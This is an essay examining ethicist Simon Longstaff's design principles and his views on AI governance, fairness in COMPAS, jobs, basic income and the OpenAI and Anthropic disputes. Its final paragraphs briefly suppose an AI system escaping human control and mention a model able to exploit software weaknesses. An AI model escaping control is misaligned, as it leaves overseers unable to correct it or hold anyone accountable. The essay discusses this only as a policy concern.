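| Ought before can | Ask whether a thing should exist before asking whether you can build it | The revived dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park* |
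| Non-instrumentalism | Never make people mere parts of the machine | reCAPTCHA, a test for human users, most of whom did not know their answers trained AI |
| Self-determination | Maximise the freedom of everyone affected, including non-users | Pokémon Go, which sent crowds to places whose owners had not agreed |
| Responsibility | Anticipate all possible uses | Autonomous weapons, and who answers for their mistakes |
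| Net benefit | Maximise good and minimise harm | A modified mousepox virus, meant to make mice infertile, that killed them |
| Fairness | Treat like cases alike and different cases differently | COMPAS, a program used in criminal sentencing |
| Accessibility | Design for the most vulnerable user | An artificial heart that fits 86 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women |
| Purpose | Be honest and clear about what the product does, and make it work | Swimwear with a label warning against wearing it in water |

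The psychologist Steven Pinker argued against this kind of caution in 2015, when he told bioethicists to "get out of the way" of research that could save lives. Beard and Longstaff accept that delay has an ethical downside, but reply that the best protection against a harmful technology is for it not to exist, and that this protection is lost once somebody builds it.

### COMPAS

COMPAS is the hardest test of the principles among the case studies. Some US states use the program to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend, and the estimate can affect a prison sentence or parole. According to Beard and Longstaff, it was right about 60 per cent of the time for black and white offenders alike, so on one measure it was fair. But it tended to overestimate the risk from black offenders and underestimate the risk from white ones.

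They write that equal accuracy and equal errors are mathematically incompatible, which is slightly imprecise. The two conflict when "accuracy" means that a high-risk label is equally reliable for each group, and the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, a program labels 60 per cent of the reoffenders high-risk, and 60 per cent of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend. In the first group it labels 50 people high-risk, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of the 50 who don't reoffend. In the second group it labels 20 people high-risk, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10 per cent of the 80 who don't reoffend. Better engineering may narrow this gap, but it can't close it while the program still labels some people wrongly and the groups reoffend at different rates.

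The principle of fairness therefore requires designers to justify the difference but can't settle which measure they should choose. Fairness also involves procedure, since an offender needs some way to challenge the score. Beard and Longstaff want independent auditors to be able to inspect such a system even when its maker treats the code as a trade secret.

Under the principle of net benefit, however, even a flawed program might be justified if it improves on judges, who are also inconsistent. A 2006 inquiry by the Australian Law Reform Commission found "compelling evidence" of inconsistency in federal sentencing. But in a study the authors cite, human assessors did slightly better than COMPAS, so its makers would have to prove the benefit. The principle of purpose requires honesty about a product's limits, and judges in Wisconsin had similarly recommended that courts see a discussion of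 a score's limitations along with the score. Non-instrumentalism raises the further concern that a score leaves out anything important about a person that isn't in the data.

Beard and Longstaff ask whether a less unfair system is acceptable when the existing one is plainly unfair, and they leave the question open. But elsewhere they say that nobody should design a technology unless it satisfies every principle. Read literally, this would rule out COMPAS even if it treated offenders better than judges do. The principles show clearly what is at stake in the case, but they don't settle whether using COMPAS would be acceptable.

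### Who applies the principles

Beard and Longstaff offer principles rather than detailed rules because they fear that rules would produce a culture of compliance, in which designers tick boxes and stop feeling responsible. They also want the principles to cover everything from wheelbarrows to synthetic biology, and engineers know better than ethicists how, for example, an off-switch for a living organism would work.

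Longstaff takes a similar view of business. In an interview with *Public Accountant*, he recalled the former federal treasurer Peter Costello telling him that business leaders complained of too much regulation but also asked exactly where the line was. Longstaff thought Costello had a point, because leaders who won't take responsibility without a precise rule can expect the government to write one.

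In return for this freedom, designers must show publicly how they applied each relevant principle, in terms a reasonable outsider can understand and an independent party can check. If they set a principle aside, they must answer "if not, why not, and what else?" The hope was that approved products would eventually carry a mark, much as electrical goods do.

One objection is that broad principles aren't binding, so a company can publish a fluent statement and carry on as before. Beard and Longstaff concede that their framework "isn't a silver bullet", and point out that malpractice persists in medicine despite clear guidelines. But the comparison makes their position look weaker, because licensing boards and courts back medical guidelines. Beard and Longstaff leave it to governments to decide which principles, if any, should be compulsory.

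The principles also conflict. Designers should maximise freedom, for instance, but may limit it to protect human dignity, as with a website on which people could sell themselves into slavery. The report's example is easy to decide, but most real cases won't be. The report offers some help, such as a rule against trading people's interests for mere efficiency, but it gives no general ranking of the principles. Longstaff would probably say that no ranking could work, given what he had written about dilemmas since 1996. That may be true, but without one, a company under commercial pressure can choose whichever principle suits it. Having to give its reasons in public would at least make this easier to spot.

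### The AI edition and the Gradient Institute

In May 2026 the Centre published *Ethical By Design*, an AI version of the principles. It lists Aubrey Blanche as its author, not Longstaff or Beard. Blanche had spent more than 13 years in multinational technology companies before joining the Centre as Director of Ethical Advisory & Strategic Partnerships. The edition keeps eight principles and pairs each with practical steps.

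According to The Ethics Centre's *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026), the AI edition applies the same foundations in a new way. It covers the environmental cost of training and running large models, the hidden labour of data labellers and content moderators, and the risks of synthetic material such as deepfakes. It also covers systems whose results even their designers can't fully explain, and which now help decide who gets a loan or a job interview.

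Some of this was already present in 2018, when Beard and Longstaff listed the state of the environment as a measure of benefit and complained that reCAPTCHA users were training AI without knowing it. Blanche's edition makes these concerns central and extends them to paid workers. Longstaff's own proposals for governing AI draw on the same principles, but the new edition's wording primarily shows the Centre's position and is only indirect evidence of his.

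He is also linked to the Gradient Institute, an independent Australian non-profit that has worked on AI research and policy since 2019. The institute's *Our Team* page lists him by his Ethics Centre title, among academics and other outside experts, but his individual page gives no role or dates. According to the *Advisory Board* page, the institute's advisory board has members from several fields, including practical moral philosophy. He most likely sits on it, or once did. Nothing on the site suggests that he does technical research there.

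## His public views on artificial intelligence

Longstaff has written little on AI at length. He has given his views mainly in a short essay, *AI and rediscovering our humanity* (Longstaff, 2025), and in his 2026 Day One interview with Healy, in which he called himself "a great supporter of AI". He wants people to use it as widely as possible to support what they do. But he thinks AI lacks an ethical foundation. He told Healy that a great ballet dancer needs a firm floor and could do nothing on a bed of jelly, and he thinks AI is in roughly that position now.

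### Limits, disclosure and approval

His first proposal is that makers should limit affordances, the uses a design makes possible. Anyone, including a child, can fire an ordinary handgun, but a fingerprint reader in the grip would restrict it to the licensed owner. Since manufacturers could fit one, Longstaff holds them partly responsible when a child kills another child by accident. He gave Healy the same answer about users who made sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, and about language models that amplify human bias over skin tone or postcode. In his view, makers can predict such harms even if they don't intend them, and are responsible if they do nothing.

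The comparison between handguns and AI is weaker than it looks. A fingerprint reader can restrict a gun to its licensed owner, but the owner can still use it to commit murder. Harmful and harmless requests to a language model are often identical. A programmer who wants to repair a software flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it may both ask the model to find it. Any limit on such requests will block some honest users or let some dishonest ones through. Longstaff's argument works best where blocking a use would obstruct almost no honest users, as with sexual images of real people made without their consent.

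As in *Ethical by Design*, Longstaff wants makers to account for what they have built and let an independent party check it. With AI, he thinks they should state the core values and principles behind a system and show how these are present in it. They should then keep a lasting record, perhaps on a blockchain, so that nobody can quietly alter the system later. He leaves the choice of values to the makers, so he thinks the scheme would not hold back innovation. He advises buyers to ask a supplier for this information and go elsewhere if the supplier can't provide it.

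That freedom means a company could openly declare bad values and still meet every requirement. Disclosure helps the buyer but does little for other people the system harms. It is also hard to see how a maker could show that values are "present" in a model when, as Longstaff himself says, nobody can trace how such models reach their results. Testing a model in many situations gives outsiders evidence, but not proof, of how it will behave in the next one. A blockchain could confirm that a model's file has not changed, but not that the model will behave well when people put it to a new use.

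Longstaff would also require the most dangerous AI systems to go through an approval process like the one for medicines. Makers would have to show that a system had a clear purpose, achieved it and was safe. Routine automation would not need approval. His example of a system that might need it is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report on what AI policy could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), contains a good argument for this. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, the opacity of AI is a reason to require evidence before a product can be sold, because companies will then gather it.

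A clear purpose is hard to define for a general-purpose AI model. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* defines approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on a minimum of experiments. The paper says this approach may suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. A trial of a blood-pressure drug measures blood pressure, but a general-purpose model drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions, so a trial has no single result to measure. The model's abilities also change when customers connect it to new tools.

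Delay also does more harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a Substack essay, argues that holding back one frontier model holds back all its uses at once, from reading scans to detecting fraud, and that large companies survive such delays more easily than start-ups. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the White House's 2026 order on frontier AI already works as a gate in practice. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable and later re-released it with new guardrails, and nobody outside knows what made it too dangerous or what would have made it safe enough.

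Longstaff's gate could still work in a narrower form. A regulator could approve particular products, such as a program for diagnosing cancer, much as it approves drugs. It could test general-purpose models for specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, rather than assess their purpose. His choice of Mythos as an example suggests he was already thinking more about what a system can do than what it is for. But such a gate needs published thresholds, and he does not propose any.

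### Necessary fictions

Longstaff says that when an AI system causes harm, society should treat the chief executive of the company using it as having known what the system was doing, even if the company cannot find out why the harm happened. He calls this a "necessary fiction".

He takes the idea from ministerial responsibility, the convention that an Australian minister answers to parliament for whatever their department does. No minister can watch every public servant, but parliament holds the minister responsible anyway because otherwise nobody could hold power to account. Longstaff adds that ministers volunteer for the job knowing what it involves. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who chooses to use a system that nobody fully understands must accept responsibility for what it produces.

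But a minister can order the department to change, while a hospital can't retrain a model it licenses. If the fault lies in the training data, penalising the hospital may not fix it for other customers. Longstaff partly anticipates this by putting the burden on users only to the extent that the makers have first "discharged all of their ethical obligations", meaning the limits and disclosures he had already described.

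Read strictly, that condition might mean the fiction never applies, since no maker can yet show everything he asks for. He also doesn't explain who should pay when a maker has met only part of its duty. It would be more workable for the injured person to claim from the company that used the system, and for that company to recover the cost from the maker if the maker was at fault.

There is probably no need to pretend that the chief executive knew. The law often punishes people more severely for harm they knowingly cause, and it would be unjust to do so based on a fiction. Longstaff's purpose requires only that somebody explain what happened, compensate the victims and stop it from happening again. A rule could impose those duties openly, whatever the executive knew.

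Existing law may already partly do this. Petrin (2026) finds that corporate liability doctrines can broadly be adapted to AI, and that harm to outsiders can also lead to claims against directors and officers. *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, by Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, examines how generative AI affects directors' duty of care and whether a bot could be liable as a shadow director, someone who in effect directs a company without holding the office.

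In the foreword to *Ethics in the Boardroom*, a 2026 guide from The Ethics Centre and the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), Longstaff and AICD head Mark Rigotti trace everything an organisation does back to its directors. Longstaff would presumably also look for a human being responsible for what an organisation's AI does. At the guide's launch webinar, he warned boards that the limited explainability of many AI models would bring profound challenges, and urged them to be honest with staff, customers and shareholders, according to AICD's *Ethics in the boardroom* (2026).

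The guide's pages on AI, which name no individual author, include a hypothetical case that shows a drawback of strict responsibility: people who must answer for a system they can't question may simply obey it. In the case, an aged care provider uses cameras and AI to predict falls, and injuries decrease. But staff respond to alerts even when they judge the risk to be manageable, because they fear legal action if they ignore one and someone falls. The residents feel watched and lose confidence.

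### The consoling doctor and the sine wave

Longstaff thinks AI will force people to ask what is distinctive about being human. His main example is a doctor telling a patient that she has only months to live. A robot may soon be able to convincingly place a hand on her shoulder, but Longstaff thinks the doctor's touch has a meaning that no simulation can have, because the doctor will also die one day and she and the doctor both know it.

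To explain the difference, he says that machines are digital while humans are "wholly analogue". An analogue sine wave is a perfectly smooth curve. A computer has to turn it into bits, and he told Healy that this leaves jagged edges, however fine. The digital copy can get closer to the original but never match it exactly.

For a sine wave, this is mostly wrong. Suppose that a signal contains no frequency as high as B cycles per second. According to the sampling theorem, which engineers usually credit to Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, 2B samples a second are enough to determine the entire curve, including every point between the samples. The formula is

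x(t) = Σ x(nT) · sinc((t − nT)/T)

where T is the time between samples, n runs through all the whole numbers, and sinc(u) means sin(πu)/(πu), with a value of 1 at u = 0. Each sample contributes a smooth ripple, and the ripples add up to the original wave. A tone of 1,000 cycles a second therefore needs only slightly more than 2,000 samples a second, and the curve that comes back has no jagged edges at all. The familiar picture of a staircase shows the stored values held flat until the next one arrives. Audio equipment filters the steps out.

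Longstaff is partly right, because the theorem assumes exact samples and a real computer rounds them. With 16 bits there are 65,536 levels, so rounding shifts a sample by at most about one part in 131,000 of the full range. More bits make the error smaller but never zero. But every real analogue circuit adds noise, and so does living tissue. Once the rounding error is well below that noise, the digital copy loses nothing that the analogue original could reliably convey. It is also doubtful that people are "wholly analogue", since nerve cells send many of their signals as all-or-nothing pulses.

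Even if the gap were real, it would not explain why a machine can't understand death, because an analog computer would understand it no better than a digital one. The claim about the doctor is stronger without the sine wave. It needs only two premises, neither of which depends on how the machine stores numbers: that patients value comfort from someone who shares their fate, and that a machine does not face death as a person does.

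The first premise is a claim about patients, who differ. Some would rather talk at three in the morning to a machine that has time for them than wait for a hurried doctor at nine. A doctor's mortality also doesn't guarantee any skill at consoling people. The second premise is plausible for present systems, but Longstaff asserts it without much argument, and he would need to say more about a future machine that had experiences and could permanently lose them.

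Longstaff also says that people pay more for hand-cut chips and artisanal bread because they like things that bear the mark of their maker. He has not had an AI avatar made from his collected work, partly because he thinks the personal element would matter even if the avatar performed as well as he does. He also describes a safety system that stops a conveyor belt when a worker's hand gets too close. No colleague has cared enough to shout "stop", and he fears that a workplace run this way would gradually lose the habit of care. He offers no evidence for that. His concern is hardly a reason to remove the machine, but it is a reason to keep colleagues looking out for one another while using it.

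### Pathologists and the end of jobs

Longstaff predicted mass job losses well before ChatGPT. In *Are we ready for the world to come?* (2020), he wrote that "the days of mass employment are soon to be over" for workers "from miners to pathologists". In response to the common argument that new technology has always created new jobs, he argued that machines used to improve only when humans improved them, but can now acquire skills for themselves and expand into new niches. If so, machines may take the new jobs as well.

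This is a serious argument, but it doesn't show that jobs will disappear. People can keep paid work even when machines are better at everything, if machine time is scarce enough that its owners save it for other tasks. But the wages might be very low, which would leave much of Longstaff's worry intact. His timing is easier to judge. Six years later, most working-age people in rich countries still have jobs.

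In 2025 he was more specific, writing that radiologists and pathologists would be "amongst the earliest" to be made redundant by expert systems. In 2026 he told Healy that AI could outperform many pathologists and yet "you haven't seen a reduction in the number of pathologists". His emphasis had moved a long way in less than a year, and he now used medicine to show why professions survive. The two statements are consistent, since the first is a forecast and the second describes the present.

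The limited figures available support the later remark. In September 2025, the month of his essay, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US radiology programs were offering a record number of training places and that vacancies were at an all-time high. Hospitals don't usually train more people for jobs they expect AI to take over. But training takes years and AI has improved quickly since then, so the forecast may have been early rather than wrong.

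The reason he gives for pathologists' survival doesn't fit their work, since they mostly report to other doctors and seldom sit with patients. If doctors keep their jobs because they console people, that protects family doctors and oncologists, but pathologists should be among the first to go, as he originally wrote. Their survival is better explained by factors such as growing demand for tests, or the need for someone to sign the report and take responsibility for it.

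Longstaff responds to the loss of jobs by distinguishing jobs from work. He defines a job as a contract to do something for a wage, and work as any useful or meaningful activity. Much work has never been a job, such as parents raising children, or elders and artists keeping a culture going. He argues that people need jobs mainly for the income, so if a society could provide the income some other way, people would still have plenty to do. He may underrate other benefits of jobs, such as company, routine and standing. Child-rearing is also an awkward example, because the women who did most of it without pay often depended on a husband's wage.

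He cites ancient Athens as a precedent. Slaves did much of the hard labour, and citizens spent their days in the courts and the assembly. He calls slavery "pernicious" and argues only that those citizens led meaningful lives without jobs. Many of them did work, though, as farmers and craftsmen. More importantly, citizens had political power and the richer ones owned the slaves, whereas a clerk who loses a job to AI doesn't own the AI. Longstaff's second precedent, Indigenous life in Australia before colonisation, avoids this problem. People spent part of their time getting food and the rest on family, art and spiritual life, which they could do because they had the use of the land.

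He thinks the transition could otherwise turn violent. He told Healy that a disgruntled middle class had led every revolution that troubled the world. The Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people overthrew their masters, is a clear exception, but the political danger he describes doesn't depend on the claim being true of every revolution.

### The universal commons

Longstaff bases his case for a basic income on ownership. He argues that a farmer who grows potatoes for profit pays for land and labour, but pays less than the true value of the clean water, clean air and peaceful society that the business also needs. Because everyone helps to provide these things or owns them in common, everyone is due a share of the profits. He therefore sees the payment as a return on property, not a favour to people without jobs. He worked on this idea, the universal commons, for several years with the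 businessman and philanthropist Alan Schwartz.

The Ethics Centre's *Ethics Explainer* (2018) on basic income, which is not by Longstaff, gives older arguments from need, such as Thomas More's that everyone should have a livelihood so that nobody has to steal. For the argument from ownership, *Common Wealth Dividends*, a monograph on such payments, names Thomas Paine's 1797 pamphlet *Agrarian Justice* and Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend as the standard examples.

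Schwartz founded his own project in 2017, according to the author's note to *Returning value to profit*, and it had a different emphasis. In *A better measure of value*, Schwartz (2018) wrote that philanthropy would never do enough good while the economy's foundations were broken. *Challenges Within 'Global Overhaul' of the Economy* (Coggan, 2018) reported that he planned a prize for a standard measure of social and natural capital, so that people could trade in things like literacy and healthy ecosystems. Katharine McKinnon of La Trobe University objected that putting a price on such things "emptied out their social importance". Coggan's article does not mention a basic income. Longstaff's version does not need a full market, but it still needs some estimate of what businesses owe.

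A payment based on that estimate might not be enough to live on. Paying about 21 million Australian adults A$30,000 a year would cost A$630 billion, most of what the federal government now collects in a year, before any savings on existing pensions and benefits. A share based on the value of the commons could be far smaller, and the argument doesn't tie it to the cost of living. Much of the profit from AI may also go to overseas companies that Australia can't easily tax. Longstaff's example of lithium partly addresses this. He estimates that between 1 and 4 per cent of its value stays in Australia, and he hopes that machines could do the dirty and dangerous processing there so that the rest stays too.

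### OpenAI, Anthropic and loss of control

Healy asked him about Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-making company. Musk had given the charity US$38 million. Longstaff saw a conflict between two goods, keeping faith with donors and building the technology, which needed billions that only investors would provide. He reasoned that, since "ought implies can", Sam Altman may not have been obliged to keep OpenAI a charity. But he thought Altman should have told the donors, asked for their consent or offered their money back, and promised that profit would remain a means to the original purpose. He said he didn't know whether this had happened. He did not address the option of leaving the technology to others if OpenAI could not build it as a charity.

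Longstaff sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, which Healy summarised as the company's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous warfare. Longstaff's reason was that Anthropic's Mythos could attack any computer system and had no limits on what it could be used to do. He thought it irresponsible to hand over such a weapon without restriction, even for lawful uses. Suppliers of weaker tools might reasonably decide otherwise. He told Healy that he uses Claude, Anthropic's model, and that the dispute had influenced his choice. He didn't ask whether Anthropic should have built Mythos, although his principle of "ought before can" raises that question.

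Longstaff says very little about whether people might lose control of AI. In 2020 he noted that machines were developing the ability to improve themselves, but he drew conclusions only about employment. When Healy asked what keeps him up at night, he said it was the lack of discussion about what kind of society people want once they harness AI fully. In his articles for the Centre from December 2025 to late November 2026, he mentions AI once, in passing, as a technology that may prove a blessing or a curse.

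The Centre's website carries a direct warning about loss of control, but the company director and investor Stéphane Chatonsky wrote it, not Longstaff. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) calls for an international scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change. Longstaff's proposals mostly concern people who misuse AI or deploy it carelessly, though an approval gate might also catch a system likely to escape control. The necessary fiction would be of little use after an escape, because it depends on someone still being able to hold the company to account.
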